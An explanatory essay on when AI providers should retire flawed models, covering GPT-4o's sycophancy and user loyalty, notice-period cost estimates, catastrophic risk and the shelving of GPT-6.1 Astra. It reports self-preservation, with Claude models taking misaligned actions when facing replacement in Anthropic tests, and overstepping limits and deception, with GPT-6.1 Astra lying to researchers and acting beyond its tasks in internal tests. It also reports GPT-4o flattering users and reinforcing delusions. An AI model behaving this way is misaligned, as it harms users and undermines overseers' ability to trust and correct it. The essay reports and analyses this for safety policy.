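The newer models were better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice, such as medical advice that should come from a doctor. Both differences had small *p*-values, which means that chance is unlikely to explain them. The newer models were about as empathetic as GPT-4o, although many of its defenders called them cold.

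The two models differed much more in particular conversations than in the averages. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection averaged 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5 mini's score never fell below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retiree gradually becomes dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange, while GPT-5 mini's stayed near 10. But with a user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5 mini scored 7.64.

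Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini would therefore have traded some risks for others. The overall scores don't differ significantly, even though crisis detection counts for the largest share of the score (30%). A provider might still prefer the newer model, because failing to notice that a teenager is suicidal is worse than giving mediocre advice about panic attacks.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users found GPT-4o more empathetic because its answers varied more and users remembered the best ones. This is speculative, since the researchers didn't ask any users. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, yet nobody campaigned to save it. Keeman and Keeman say this is because fewer people used o4-mini for conversation.

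The comparison has several weaknesses. One of the researchers founded the company that makes the AI judge, and they haven't yet checked its scores against clinicians' ratings. Five runs of the same script aren't five independent situations, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 2,100 answers implies. Paying users who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 moved to GPT-5.2, not GPT-5 mini. The researchers also used the API, so they may not have tested the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users loved.

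None of the scripts involves a user with delusions, and ten messages can't show a dependence that develops over months. The results are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o could miss a crisis that a newer model would catch, but they don't show whether GPT-4o caused the harms alleged in the lawsuits.

### Does loyalty protect a flawed model?

On November 6, 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later apologized for the phrasing but stood by his reasoning, according to VentureBeat. He argued that OpenAI's training had made the model prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions. He also saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal.

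He had in mind *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a training method in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model becomes more agreeable. Users then enjoy it more and spend more time with it, and some become attached. When the provider tries to remove the model, those users object, and the provider may keep it.

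GPT-4o could gain defenders without wanting anything or knowing that OpenAI planned to retire it, just as a soft drink can have fans who may force its manufacturer to bring back an old recipe.

Loyal users can protect a model from retirement by objecting to it. This differs from Anthropic's tests, in which some Claude models themselves took misaligned actions when they faced replacement. A developer can look for that behavior by giving a model a chance to resist and watching what it does. The same test wouldn't detect the protection that comes from users' loyalty, since the model may do nothing except give pleasant answers. Training a model to accept its retirement wouldn't remove this protection either, because its users would still object.

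### Is protest a sign that something is wrong?

People can be loyal to a model because it helps them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that some GPT-4o users, especially socially excluded or neurodivergent ones, could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it like a journal. Many disabled users who answered the survey on GPT-4o called it an important accessibility aid. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist, wasn't surprised that people bond with chatbots, since they also form strong feelings for cars and houses. Those feelings form without any flattery, so attachment alone doesn't prove that a model is manipulative.

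Removing the model can also do harm. Johnson expected that healthy users might be fine, but that some of the most attached would grieve as if they had lost a friend, because they would be losing a support system they relied on. If those users are also the ones a flawed model is most likely to harm, removing it suddenly could hurt the people the removal is meant to protect. This is a good reason to offer them help, and to give notice if the model is safe enough to keep running in the meantime, but a weaker reason to keep it indefinitely, since their attachment may grow.

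Roon's argument is also hard to refute because he can discount anything users write in the model's favor. Whether they complain or explain how the model helped them, he can say that it has captured them.

A protest against removing a model is stronger evidence that the model is flawed if users rarely protest the removal of sound models. Suppose 20 of 100 popular models have a serious flaw, and users protest the removal of 60% of the flawed models and 50% of the sound ones. They would protest for 12 flawed models and 40 sound ones, so a model that drew a protest would have a 23% chance of being flawed (12 / 52), barely more than the original 20%. If users protested for only 10% of the sound models, the chance would be 60% (12 / 20). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But some users have also objected to losing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, which suggests that people don't defend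 only the most flattering models.

Roon's position is easier to defend if he claims only that loyalty makes a flawed model harder to remove. A provider should then treat protest as evidence of how much removal would hurt users, and use other evidence to judge whether the model is dangerous. It could, for example, compare how users of the old and new models are sleeping, working and getting on with other people several months later.

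### How much is longer notice worth?

Developers' costs are easier to put into dollars than users' grief. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 applications depend on a flawed model and that each late migration costs $5,000 in repairs and lost business. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations are late with about 60 days' notice, and 13% with a year's notice.

saving from longer notice = applications × cost of a late migration × reduction in the late share

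= 10,000 × $5,000 × (0.89 − 0.13) = $38 million

Giving a year's notice instead of 60 days adds 305 days and saves about $125,000 for each extra day. The longer notice is worth giving only if the flawed model does less than about $125,000 more harm per day than its replacement would.

Suppose, again for illustration, that society values preventing a death at $10 million. If, in those ten months, the flaw caused four deaths that the replacement would have avoided, a year's notice would cost $40 million in lives, more than the $38 million it saved.

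The estimate of $125,000 per extra day is probably too high, because the 13% comes from the Assistants API, which isn't a model, and six months' notice of model retirements seems to have helped much less. If extending notice from 60 to 180 days reduced the late share by only five percentage points, roughly the difference in Kim's uncorrected data, it would save $2.5 million, or about $21,000 per extra day.

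The flaw should do less harm each day as developers move their applications to other models, which makes a longer notice period before removal somewhat more attractive. The provider can also reduce the harm during the move by adding filters or restricting access.

An average cost of $5,000 doesn't show the big differences between applications. A hobbyist may lose nothing, while a hospital may lose a tool that helps doctors find sepsis. Giving the hospital extra time, under supervision, often makes more sense than giving everyone a year.

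Developers gain from longer notice before a flawed model is retired, while the harm may fall on their users or on strangers. A provider that responds mainly to complaints will tend to keep the model too long, because developers can complain about a deadline but people the model hasn't harmed yet can't complain about the harm.

### Why the calculation fails for a catastrophe

Suppose a model might help somebody start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $10 trillion. If the chance of this is 1 in 10 million each day, the expected harm is $1 million a day, eight times what the extra notice saves. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected harm is $100,000 a day, slightly less than a year's notice saves. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to tell these two cases apart, so the calculation can't settle the decision.

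Removing a safe model by mistake is easier to correct than keeping a dangerous one. A provider that removes a model and then learns it was safe can switch it back on and compensate customers, but it can't undo a pandemic that a model it kept running helped cause. When the evidence is uncertain, this favors removing the model while the provider investigates.

If a flawed model causes steady harm, its provider can track incidents and shorten the notice period if they increase. This doesn't work for a flaw that could cause a catastrophe, because the first incident may be the one the provider needed to prevent. A public notice period could even increase the danger if the provider explained the flaw, because criminals would learn what the model could do and how long they had to use it.

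The main exception is when removal could also kill people. A sudden shutdown might leave hospitals without a diagnostic tool, or a suicidal user without the only support they trust. The provider then has to compare two irreversible harms, and might keep the model running for a few supervised customers. But it would have to be sure those customers couldn't trigger the catastrophe themselves.

### Stopping a model before anyone depends on it

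OpenAI faced a much easier decision with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

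No customer's software used GPT-6.1 Astra, so the number of dependent applications in the calculation above was zero, and no member of the public was attached to it. OpenAI had still spent money on the model, and customers had to do without its improvements. But nobody lost anything they were already using, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had launched earlier that month.

People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be especially good at working without human help. That ability would have encouraged developers to build the model into their products and leave it unsupervised. If the same test results had come six months after a release, they would have been more alarming and harder to act on.

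Stopping a model before release works only if the tests find the flaw. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on these results, but its decision isn't good evidence of what it would do about a flaw in a model that millions of people use.

### Has a provider ever withdrawn a popular model at once for safety?

It is hard to find a clear example. The best-known cases each lack something:

| Withdrawal | Did many people depend on it? | Was removal immediate? | Main reason |
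|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and Galactica | No, they lasted hours or days | Yes | Toxic or false output |
| GPT-4o's April 2025 update | Not on the update, which was new | Within days | Excessive flattery |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI restored it | A simpler menu |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Yes, but far fewer | No, after 15 days' notice | Low use and better successors |
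| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Probably not many, since they were new | Yes, but Anthropic restored them | A government order |

The April 2025 reversal comes closest, because OpenAI acted quickly on a flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the company had the previous version of GPT-4o ready, and people had used the update too briefly to build much around it. Most users probably welcomed the reversal.

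Other examples may exist, and some may look like routine retirements. A provider facing lawsuits has a reason not to say publicly that its model was dangerous, since the plaintiffs could quote the statement. OpenAI's stated reasons for the February removal didn't include safety, although officials had reportedly discussed GPT-4o's potential for harm.

There may be no clear precedent because no widely used model has yet been dangerous enough to justify immediate removal, or because providers tolerate flaws in popular models that they wouldn't accept in new ones. GPT-4o offers some support for the second explanation, since OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for months after saying that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. But OpenAI had added safeguards, and may have judged the remaining risk acceptable.

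It is partly reasonable to set a higher bar for removing a model than for refusing to release one, because removal disrupts people who already rely on it. The gap should shrink as the possible harm grows, and almost disappear for a catastrophic flaw. A provider is more likely to follow this principle if it decides before release which test results would make it withdraw the model. Otherwise it will have to set that standard while customers are complaining and revenue is at stake.
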